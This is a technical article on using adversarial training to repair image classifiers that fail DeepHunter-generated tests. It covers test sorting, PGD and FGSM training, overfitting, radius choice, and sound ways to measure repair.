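Any image within the radius is at most about 1.7 away on the same measure. Brightening a real photograph by 0.2 usually moves it slightly less than 11.1, because pixel values above 0.8 reach full brightness before rising by the full 0.2. Most people would still recognise the brightened picture, and this change is about the largest that DeepHunter's default limit on pixel values allows.

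Pixel distance works reasonably well for brightness but badly for rotation. Yan and colleagues measured an average $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.986 for DeepHunter's images on LeNet-1, against 0.3 for PGD's. Almost every DeepHunter digit therefore had at least one pixel that changed from nearly black to nearly white or back. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can do that at the edge of a stroke, and so can scrambling the whole image, so the distance can be close to its maximum of 1 in both cases.

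Euclidean distance has a wider range, but it can rank images in the wrong order. Suppose a slight rotation of a handwritten 3 switches 60 pixels between black and white, while adding two short strokes that turn it into an 8 switches only 12. The rotated 3 is $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ from its seed, and the 8 is only $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ away. A distance threshold of 5 would discard the rotated image, even though it is still a 3, and keep the 8.

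The remedy is to record the rotation or shift separately, apply it to the seed, and measure the remaining pixel changes from the transformed seed, as Xie and colleagues do for DeepHunter's own limit. A digit rotated by 10 degrees and then brightened by 0.02 is recorded as "10 degrees, 0.02", which is far more informative than a distance near 1. The brightening alone would fit within the radius, but the rotation puts the test outside the perturbation set, which may be why a later repair fails.

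### What caused the failures?

When DeepHunter has applied several changes in a row, the tester needs to know which of them mattered. The last change always triggered the error, because DeepHunter never modifies an image that already fails. The tester can apply that change alone to the seed. If the network fails again, the change is sufficient by itself; otherwise, the failure depends on a combination of changes.

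It also helps to count the failing tests by seed. On CIFAR-10, Mzoughi and colleagues found that DeepHunter caused at least one failure for 72% of seeds, although only 6% of its generated images failed. A large batch can therefore cover few different seeds. Five hundred altered versions of one cat add much less to a training set than single versions of five hundred cats. Retraining on a narrow set of seeds can also reduce clean accuracy, as Vekariya and colleagues found.

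The wrong answers can also reveal a shared cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 MNIST digits, 30 from each class, to increase coverage. The network then classified 135 of them (45%) as an 8. Only 30 of the digits were 8s, so it gave the same wrong answer for at least 105 others, over a third of the set.

In this case the search was largely the cause. Images of an 8 activated more of this network's neurons than most other digits did, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make every image look like an 8. A tester who finds a cluster like this should apply the suspected change to new images without any search. For example, if brightening ordinary photographs by 0.15 makes many of them fail, the network has a real weakness to brightness. If few of them fail, the cluster may come more from the generator than from the network.

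Inspecting each cluster need not take long. Riccio and Tonella cite an experiment by Attaoui and colleagues in which people who saw five images with common features identified the cause of the failures as well as people who saw 10 to 15.

### Which tests to discard

Yan and colleagues argue for discarding invalid tests by analogy with software. Programs have preconditions, and failing on an input that violates them is not evidence of poor quality. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a square-root function should reject a negative number. An image classifier has no such check and will name an animal for any picture it gets. Discarding invalid tests also makes practical sense because some have no right answer to learn. A completely white road has no correct steering angle, so a network can only "repair" that failure by memorising an arbitrary one.

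A strict filter may also remove strange images that expose real faults. An image can be recognisable without being realistic, as with a digitally edited dog that looks like no living dog but is plainly an animal. One of the autoencoder filters rejected 59 of 99 MNIST digits generated by DLFuzz, although people recognised all of them and nearly always agreed with the original label. If a network misclassifies a clear 5 because of faint background noise, its output depends on something unrelated to the digit, which is a fault even if no scanner will ever produce that image.

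I find this objection convincing for recognisable images, but it doesn't apply to the white roads. It also doesn't settle which failures to repair first. Riccio and Tonella regard such pixel changes as unlikely in ordinary use and more relevant to security testing. A sensible compromise is to keep the unrealistic tests in a separate group and first repair the failures that users could meet.

### Sorting the batch

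The check starts at the top of the table and stops if one of the first three rows fits. If the fourth row fits, the label needs to be corrected before the check continues. Every test that reaches the rows below the fourth is valid, and more than one of those rows may apply.

| What the check finds | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People can't recognise anything from the task | An all-white driving scene | Discard it, and tighten the generator's limits if there are many |
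| People disagree about the label | A blurred house number | Set it aside; don't train on it or count it in the repair rate |
| People agree on a new label, and the network gave that label | A 5 that has become a 1, which the network called a 1 | Discard it as a failure, because the network was right |
| People agree on a new label, but the network gave another | A 5 that has become a 1, which the network called a 7 | Correct the label and continue down the table |
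| The label is right and the change is within the training radius | A photograph brightened by 5/255, with a radius of 8/255 | Keep it as a direct test of adversarial training |
| The label is right, but pixel values changed by more than the radius | A photograph brightened by 0.2 | Keep it, and record the type and strength of the change |
| The label is right and the image was rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared | A 3 rotated by 10 degrees | Keep it, record the angle or shift, and measure other changes from the rotated or shifted seed |
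| The image is recognisable but unrealistic | A clear 5 on a noisy background | Keep it in a separate group and report its repair rate separately |
| Many tests share a seed, a change or a wrong answer | Hundreds of altered versions of one cat | Group them, limit how many enter the training set, and try the change on new images |

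## Running adversarial training as a repair

Standard adversarial training makes its own altered images from the ordinary training set instead of using the failing tests, and it keeps every change within the radius, so the network may never train on anything that resembles the failures. The sorted tests are still useful for choosing the radius, based on their distances from their seeds, and for checking later whether the retraining worked.

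### The procedure

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write PGD training as a short loop. With the validation step that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, recommend, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the starting weights, the radius $\varepsilon$, the step size $\alpha$ and the number of attack steps $N$. Set aside about 1,000 labelled images for validation, and keep the failing tests and their seeds out of the training set.
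2. Draw a minibatch of, say, 128 training images with their labels.
3. Move each image to a random point within the radius.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the radius and to the valid range of pixel values. Do this $N$ times.
5. Update the weights once, using the altered images and their original labels.
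6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the network has seen the whole training set, which completes one epoch.
7. Attack the validation images with PGD, and save the weights if accuracy under attack is the highest so far.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the planned number of epochs, then use the saved weights, which are often not the last ones.

Step 4 makes the method slow. Ten attack steps and a weight update take eleven gradient calculations per minibatch, while ordinary training takes one and FGSM training takes two. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM training and 105 for PGD training with seven steps. PGD training took about four times as long, as expected from eight gradient calculations instead of two.

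### Fixed or fresh adversarial examples

A tempting shortcut is to attack the original network once, add the resulting images to the training set and retrain as usual. This is a much weaker treatment. Let $\delta_0$ be the change that the attack found for an image $x$ using the original weights. Since $\delta_0$ is only one of the changes in the perturbation set $S$,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

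Retraining on a fixed batch lowers the left side, and the min-max procedure lowers the right side. The left side can fall almost to zero while the right side stays high, because the worst change for the new weights may be quite different from $\delta_0$.

For example, the seed for the three-pixel classifier in the background section was $(0.5, 0.6, 0.3)$, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ produced the failing image $(0.4, 0.7, 0.2)$. Suppose retraining on both images gives the weights $(2, 3, 1)$ and the bias $-2.9$. Both images now score 0.2, so the classifier gets them right. But the second weight has changed sign, so FGSM now lowers the second pixel. The new image is $(0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$, which scores $-0.4$, so a change of the same size still fools the classifier.

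*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) added 50,000 FGSM images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and retrained a VGG-16 on the combined set. The retrained network correctly classified 90.2% of a separate set of stored FGSM images. However, new FGSM attacks on the retrained network succeeded 44.7% of the time, down from 92.8% before retraining. Retraining on a fixed batch therefore gave some protection, but far less than the results on stored images suggested. PGD, a stronger attack, would probably have succeeded more often.

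They also tried DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. The retrained networks classified about 90% of the stored images correctly, but a second attack fooled them 99% of the time. The 99% figure is weak evidence that retraining failed, because an attack with no fixed radius can fool almost any network by making larger changes. The success rate doesn't show whether the attack needed larger changes after retraining.

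Goodfellow, Mądry, Wong, Rice and their colleagues generated adversarial examples against the current weights. Yan and colleagues used Mądry's settings, so their PGD-trained networks presumably saw fresh examples too. Thakur and colleagues used a fixed batch, as did Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*. Retraining on the output of a coverage-guided generator, as Pei, Yan, Vekariya and their colleagues did, normally uses a fixed batch too. A poor result from a fixed batch of gradient-based examples is therefore weak evidence against the min-max procedure.

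### Starting weights, attack and mix

Durán and colleagues compared adversarial training from scratch with adversarial training that continued from the original weights. They tested both on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. Training from scratch reached a best accuracy of 96.7% on German traffic signs and 71.5% on natural scene photographs, compared with 95.3% and 69.5% when continuing from the original weights. They still recommend continuing from the original weights, which gave its best traffic sign result with only 14,400 of the 36,366 training images.

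The comparison probably makes training from scratch look better than it is. The FGSM test images targeted the original network, so a network with unrelated weights would get some of them right even without adversarial training. Durán and colleagues also didn't attack the retrained networks again. For small images the choice hardly matters, because training from scratch is fast. Wong and colleagues needed 17 minutes of PGD training on one graphics card to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a network whose original training took a lot of compute.

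The main difference between FGSM and PGD training is that FGSM is faster and PGD is more reliable. In a longer comparison by Wong and colleagues at a radius of 8/255, the best FGSM training took 12 minutes and reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under PGD attack. PGD training with seven steps took 69 minutes and reached 82.5% and 50.7%. For a single repair, PGD is worth the extra hour because FGSM training is prone to sudden collapse.

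The attack steps should together be large enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 for a radius of 8/255. These steps can move a pixel by a total of 20/255, which is more than the full width of the allowed range, 16/255. For MNIST, a common setting is 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. Wong and colleagues conclude that a rough attack is good enough for training but not for evaluation, for which they used 50 steps and ten random restarts.

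The loss can also include clean images. In the notation of Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, a factor $\beta$ sets the mix:

$$(1-\beta)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,L(\theta, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the altered version of $x$. PGD training has $\beta = 1$, an even mix has $\beta = 1/2$, and ordinary training has $\beta = 0$. A well-known variant, TRADES, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for $x$ and $x'$ differ.

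Adversarial training with TRADES loses most of its protection when the weight on its robustness penalty is too small. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) reduced this weight from 2.0 to 0.2. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.9% to 91.5%, but accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 41.5% to 3.3%. An engineer who wants to keep more clean accuracy should change the weight gradually and measure both accuracies after each change.

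### How large a radius?

Hou and Liu also trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several radii and attacked every network at all of those radii. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
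| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 29 points. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy against the largest attacks by only 6.5 points, while accuracy against the smallest attacks falls. If all the failures of interest lie within 2/255 of their seeds, training at 8/255 is worse than training at 2/255 both on clean images and under attack. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training at 8/255 lowered the same network's clean accuracy from 75.4% to 55.6%.

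Training with a random attack radius is a simple compromise. In Hou and Liu's experiments, it gave 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% under attacks of radius 8/255. Their own design takes the attack radius as an extra input and reaches 93.9% and 45.2%, but only when given the right radius for each image. With that input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.4%, still better than ordinary PGD training at that radius. Nobody knows the right value for a camera image in advance, and a rotated image has no obvious value.

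Raising the radius until it covers the failures doesn't work for large changes to photographs. Covering a brightening of 0.2 requires a radius of 0.2, which also lets an attack change each pixel independently by up to that amount. An attack could turn a light grey object with pixel values of 0.6, on a darker background of 0.3, into a uniform grey of 0.45, and no network could learn to recognise the object. A radius of 0.3 works for handwritten digits because their strokes are nearly white and their background is nearly black. Even in the worst case, a stroke of 0.7 remains visible against a background of 0.3.

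### When FGSM training collapses

An FGSM-trained network can lose all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Checking only clean and FGSM accuracy would not reveal it. When they started each FGSM step from the unaltered image, as in the original method, the CIFAR-10 network finished with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. A random start didn't help when the step was as large as 16/255, and that network had 86.1% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD.

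FGSM from an unaltered image moves almost every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the network trains only on the corners of the allowed region. It can learn to classify those correctly while still misclassifying images between them. Wong and colleagues found that the changes PGD made to images when attacking a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the region, and they suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied.

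*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation. Its experiments indicate that variety is not crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the average change shorter. The gradient at the starting point predicts the loss better over short distances than over long ones, which would explain why a random start no longer prevents the collapse at larger radii. A random start can also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

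The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on a single minibatch of training images after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, the training that had ended at 0.00% produced a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD, although its clean accuracy was only 71.1%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM training can instead continue if a few batches of PGD training after each collapse let the network recover.

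### When PGD training runs too long

PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, and ended at 48.6%. It fell from a peak of 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with a radius of 4/255.

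The remedy is to keep the best weights from the training run, as in steps 7 and 8 of the procedure. In a test with a smaller network, weights chosen using 1,000 validation images had 53.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.3% for the best weights of the whole run. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, and none worked better by itself.

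Stopping at the right time mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. PGD training with early stopping matched the published result for TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. A study that reports only the final weights may therefore understate by several points what PGD training can do. But the best weights against PGD may not be the best against rotated or blurred images, so it helps to save weights from several epochs and compare them.

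### When training never gets going

If accuracy under attack stays low even on the training images, the network has failed to learn the task rather than overfitted. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, can be the cause. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an architecture that relates patches of an image to one another, on CIFAR-10. It reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, and 94.4% with an optimiser called Lion. But Lion made a convolutional network unstable until they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay, which keeps weights small.

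Yan and colleagues' three LeNets for MNIST stayed weak under PGD even after training against it. Wong and colleagues used the same radius of 0.3 to train a network with just 16 and 32 filters in its convolutional layers, and it reached 89.9% accuracy under PGD. The LeNets have even fewer filters, which may partly explain their weakness, but a training problem seems at least as likely. Their small gains on DeepHunter's images are therefore poor evidence of what successful PGD training does.

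### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when it goes well. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For many of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel had to use a similar architecture for the comparison. Among exact matches, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

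Whether a repair is worth this price depends on how often altered images occur in use. Suppose they make up a share $q$ of all images, and retraining raises accuracy on them by $g$ points but lowers clean accuracy by $c$ points. The network makes fewer errors overall only if $qg > (1-q)c$, which means

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If retraining lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 7.6 points and raises it on altered images by a generous 30, the retrained network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 20% of images are altered. If only one image in twenty is altered, it makes more mistakes than the original. It could still be the better choice if mistakes on altered images do much more harm, as they might when someone is deliberately attacking the system.

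### What recent recipes achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. These are some of its figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026. The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
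|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Wong and colleagues (FGSM) | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network in first place. A rival seemed to have overtaken it with 75.3% accuracy, but a stronger attack lowered that figure to 73.1%. Leaderboard accuracies are therefore upper limits that a better attack can lower.

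Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger networks and far more data. The top-ranked network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. Wu and colleagues used 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, and their largest vision transformer beat the top-ranked network on both clean accuracy (95.8%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (75.0%). They didn't stop early, and longer training kept improving the results. With that much data, robust overfitting no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

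Few engineers who want to repair a network have such resources. For a small network (PreActResNet-18), *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two established methods with 81% to 82% clean accuracy and 49% to 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network of the same type on RobustBench, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached 87.4% clean accuracy and 58.5% under attack. Without extra data, about 50% accuracy under attack is a realistic target for ten classes of small photographs. Results are much worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, even the leading network on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under attack.

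## Measuring whether the failures were repaired

A retrained network can pass most of the old failing tests and still fail as often as before, because those tests cover only the failures that one search found in one network. Judging a repair takes four measurements, any of which can look good while another gets worse.

| Measurement | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Share of the old valid failing tests that the retrained network gets right | New failures on other images |
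| Break rate | Share of the old passing tests that the retrained network gets wrong | Failures on images outside the old batch |
| Fresh failure rate | Valid failing tests as a share of all tests generated from unused seeds | Harm to unaltered images |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Any change on altered images |

The repair and break rates are standard in research on editing networks. *Arachne* (2019), a tool that searches for better values of a few network weights, averages both over repeated runs. It counts an attempt as a success only if it repairs at least one failure and breaks nothing.

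The repair rate and the break rate have different denominators, so a tiny break rate can outweigh a large repair rate. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) edited an image classifier to correct one common confusion between two classes. On test images that the repair had not used, the edited classifier corrected 95.2% of 21 such errors (about 20 images). It also misclassified 0.9% of the roughly 9,100 images that the original got right (about 80 images). These new errors matter even if overall accuracy holds steady, because people may have built procedures around the original correct answers. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that some customers ask only for overall accuracy to hold, while others want no correct answer to change.

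Comparing fresh failure rates is fair only if the search effort is equal. The same generator should make the same number of images from the same seeds, once against the original network and once against the retrained one. DeepHunter starts only from seeds that the network classifies correctly. A retrained network with lower clean accuracy gets more of the difficult seeds wrong, so its search would start from an easier set. Using only seeds that both networks classify correctly removes this advantage.

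### A high repair rate with no improvement

In an invented example, a generator rotates handwritten digits by a whole number of degrees, up to 30 in either direction, and tries all 60 rotations equally often. The original network misreads every digit rotated 20 to 25 degrees clockwise and no others. After retraining, it misreads digits rotated 25 degrees clockwise or 20 to 24 degrees anticlockwise.

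| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Repair rate | 5 of 6 rotations, or 83% |
| Break rate | 5 of 54 rotations, or 9% |
| Fresh failure rate | 6 of 60 rotations before and after, or 10% |
| Clean accuracy | 100% before and after |

The repair rate is high, but the network is no better overall at classifying rotated digits. Most of its errors have shifted from digits rotated in one direction to digits rotated in the other.

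In this case the break rate would have revealed the problem. But if the engineer had retrained on the whole old batch and the network had memorised it, the repair rate would be close to 100% and the break rate close to zero, even though the network could still fail on a new digit rotated clockwise by 22 degrees. Only tests generated from unused seeds would reveal such failures.

### Some failures disappear by chance

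Retraining a network fixes some of its old failures even if the method hasn't changed. As *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) explains, two runs with the same architecture and data reach similar error rates but make their errors on different images. If an image lies so close to the boundary between two classes that half of all training runs get it right, retraining has an even chance of repairing it.

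The old failing tests probably include many such images, because the generator kept only images that the original network got wrong. Almost any other network has an advantage on that batch, and the effect can be strong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among the more accurate networks, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A retrained network that is slightly better in general could therefore seem to have repaired a good share of the old failures.

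Phang, Chen and colleagues found a similar bias with language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They removed the test questions that were easy for one model and compared 18 models on the rest. Models fine-tuned from the same base model as the filtering model did disproportionately badly. By analogy, a network trained from scratch may appear to repair more failures than one that continues from the original weights, only because it has less in common with the original.

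The remedy is to retrain a control network on ordinary images, starting from the same weights and training for the same number of epochs. If adversarial training repairs 40% of the old failures and the control repairs 30%, only the difference of 10 percentage points is evidence for adversarial training. The fresh failure rate should also be compared with the control's, because extra training can make a network better in general. This rate largely avoids the selection problem, since the generator searches for failures in each network separately.

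### Allowing for the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy overall, so a change in accuracy on a generator's images reflects both this loss and any change in robustness. Subtracting the change in clean accuracy from the change in accuracy on the generator's images roughly separates the two.

Yan and colleagues did not make this adjustment, but it can be calculated from their published figures. For example, after PGD training, LeNet-1 gained 3.4 points on DeepHunter's images and lost 1.1 on clean ones, so its adjusted change is +4.5. The table shows the result of the same subtraction for all eight networks, in percentage points.

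| Network | After PGD training | After coverage-guided retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | +3.6 | +35.4 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | +3.3 | +17.8 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| SADL-2 (SVHN) | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| SADL-3 (SVHN) | −0.4 | +3.4 |

For PGD training, the average changes from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.1, and six of the eight networks now show a gain. This suggests that much of the apparent harm was a general loss of accuracy. The pattern is clearest in the CIFAR-10 networks, which lost 5 points on clean images but less than 2 on DeepHunter's images.

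However, the adjusted figures don't show that PGD training repaired anything, because a model can show an adjusted gain even when its accuracy falls. In the other column, the largest gain by far belongs to the VGG-16 that collapsed during coverage-guided retraining. It lost 82.8 points on clean images but only 47.4 on DeepHunter's, because it had less accuracy to lose there. Its adjusted gain of 35.4 points is the difference between those two losses.

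The method assumes that a network that loses one point of accuracy on clean images should also lose one point on altered images. A proportional loss is at least as plausible. The PGD-trained VGG-16 kept about 94.6% of its original clean accuracy. If it had kept the same proportion of its 57.3% accuracy on DeepHunter's images, it would have scored about 54.2%. It actually scored 55.9%, so its adjusted gain is only 1.7 points instead of 3.6. The same calculation gives about −1.5, +0.2 and −1.1 points for the SVHN networks. The small gain on CIFAR-10 remains positive under both assumptions, but its size depends on which one is used. Neither calculation gives a repair rate, because both start from net changes in accuracy.

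Taori and colleagues use a better baseline where many networks are available. They plot the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks on a standard test set against their accuracy on a harder one and fit a curve, $\beta$. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A useful treatment should improve both effective robustness and relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the harder set when a network receives the treatment. On a test of whether networks classify neighbouring video frames consistently, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they scored that much higher than other networks of equally low clean accuracy. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on that test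 by an average of 8.5 points.

Yan's CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern. The adjusted figure helps researchers understand what PGD training does. An engineer choosing between two networks should give more weight to the unadjusted figure, because users encounter the errors whatever their cause.

### What extra training does on its own

In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 software engineering papers on testing neural networks. Nine retrained a network on the tests, and seven of those nine did not check whether the extra training would have helped by itself.

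They then measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, using one ordinary network and five that other researchers had already made robust. They trained each network further, usually for 40 epochs, on different kinds of images. For the coverage-guided version, they replaced half the training set with images that activated many neurons. They tested the retrained networks on 1,000 clean images, 1,000 images with common corruptions such as blur and altered brightness, and adversarial examples from AutoAttack with a radius of 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy for the ordinary network.

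| Further training | Clean | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary images | 94.6 | 70.4 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary images and PGD examples, half each | 93.0 | 73.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary images and images selected by neuron coverage | 93.7 | 62.9 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 71.0 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial training with images selected by neuron coverage | 75.1 | 58.9 | 23.8 |

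Training for 40 epochs with PGD examples added to the data raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.4 points, from 57.5% to 73.9%. Ordinary training for the same number of epochs raised it by 12.9 points, so the PGD examples account for only 3.5 of those points. Even that gain could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test images the margin of error for the difference between two such accuracies is about 4 points. Testing both networks on the same images probably makes the margin somewhat smaller.

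The result for neuron coverage is worse. It rose from 57.5% to 62.9%, but that is 7.5 points below the control, which used ordinary training. The coverage-guided version may have used fewer distinct images, which could explain part of the shortfall.

Full adversarial training, with PGD examples for every batch, protected the network against AutoAttack far better than mixing in some PGD examples did. But on corrupted images it reached 71.0%, almost the same as the 70.4% from ordinary training. For one of the five robust networks, further adversarial training matched further ordinary training on corrupted images, and for the other four it did worse by 0.7 to 7.5 points. These corruptions resemble some of DeepHunter's changes to pixel values, so an engineer should check what ordinary training would have done before crediting adversarial training with a gain on such images.

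Further ordinary training also made four of the five robust networks less robust to adversarial attacks, which tests on clean and corrupted images would not have revealed. One of these networks improved from 69.2% to 73.3% on corrupted images, while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 59.5% to 6.6%. A second round of repair can therefore undo an earlier one, so the tests should include both the old adversarial examples and a fresh attack.

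### Reused seeds and weak attacks

Of the nine papers that retrained a network, seven tested it on new versions of the same seeds they had used for retraining. To measure the effect of reusing seeds, Ghamizi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with reused seeds. One robust network started at 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. After adversarial training on images selected by neuron coverage, its accuracy was 50.4% with separate seeds, a loss of 9 points, and 62.7% with reused seeds, an apparent gain of 3 points.

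The same bias appeared in all twelve comparisons, which covered four networks and three ways of selecting images. It ranged from 1.3 to 38.6 points, so subtracting a typical value would not correct results such as those of Vekariya and colleagues.

A weak attack can be just as misleading. After adversarial training on images selected by neuron coverage, the originally unprotected network had an accuracy of 67.9% under FGSM, 68.8% under PGD and 23.8% under AutoAttack. The PGD result is suspicious because PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM and should find at least as many failures within the same radius. When it doesn't, the attack has most likely failed, perhaps because the gradients are misleading or the settings are poor.

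Retraining can also reduce the number of failures a coverage-guided generator finds, even if the network is still just as sensitive to rotation or brightness. If retraining changes which neurons an image activates, the search may keep different images and accumulate fewer changes. A simple check is to apply a fixed grid of changes, such as every rotation from −30 to 30 degrees, to the same new seeds for the original and retrained networks. The grid uses no feedback from the network, so retraining can't affect which images are tested.

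Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training always improves robustness the most and that guiding it with test-selection measures makes it worse. Their results support this for neuron coverage, since plain adversarial training did better under AutoAttack on all six networks, by 1.0 to 12.8 points. "Always" is too strong for the other measures, because two of them beat plain adversarial training on one network each, by less than 2 points. Plain adversarial training also left four of the five robust networks slightly or considerably worse than they started. It clearly improved only the unprotected network and the least robust of those five.

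This comparison measures protection against gradient-based attacks, where adversarial training has an obvious advantage. It also tests coverage as a way to select training images, but it does not test retraining on failures that DeepHunter generated. So it gives no reason to prefer adversarial training for repairing those failures.

### How much do results vary between runs?

Ghamizi and colleagues consider repeated runs a poor use of computing time. They ran their experiments five times and found a standard deviation below 1%. Skipping repeated runs is reasonable when measuring overall accuracy, where thousands of small differences between runs average out, but the small standard deviation is a poor guide to how reliably a method repairs a particular set of failures.

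*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five datasets, with three runs of each. One method, INNER, adjusts neurons that seem responsible for errors. On CIFAR-10, its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.09 points between runs, while its repair rate averaged 8.9% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. An engineer who ran INNER once could easily have concluded that it repaired almost nothing, or twice as much as it usually does.

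*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) gives a more extreme case, with tasks small enough to check every possible input. Retraining with extra failure cases removed every error from a network that counts symbols, in all five runs. The same approach was unreliable for a network that sorts them. With one mixture of training data, one run produced a network with no errors and another produced one with 68. The average was 15 errors, compared with 11 after ordinary training. The error-free network came from about 30 exploratory runs, and anyone who saw only that network would have concluded that the retraining worked, even though it increased the average number of errors.

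The number of failures found also varies from one search to the next. *DiffGAN* (2024) reports repeated searches for images on which two networks disagree. On MNIST, the number of images found by an older tool, DRfuzz, had a standard deviation of up to 21% of its average. So if one search finds 500 failures before retraining and another finds 420 afterwards, the 16% drop could easily be due to chance.

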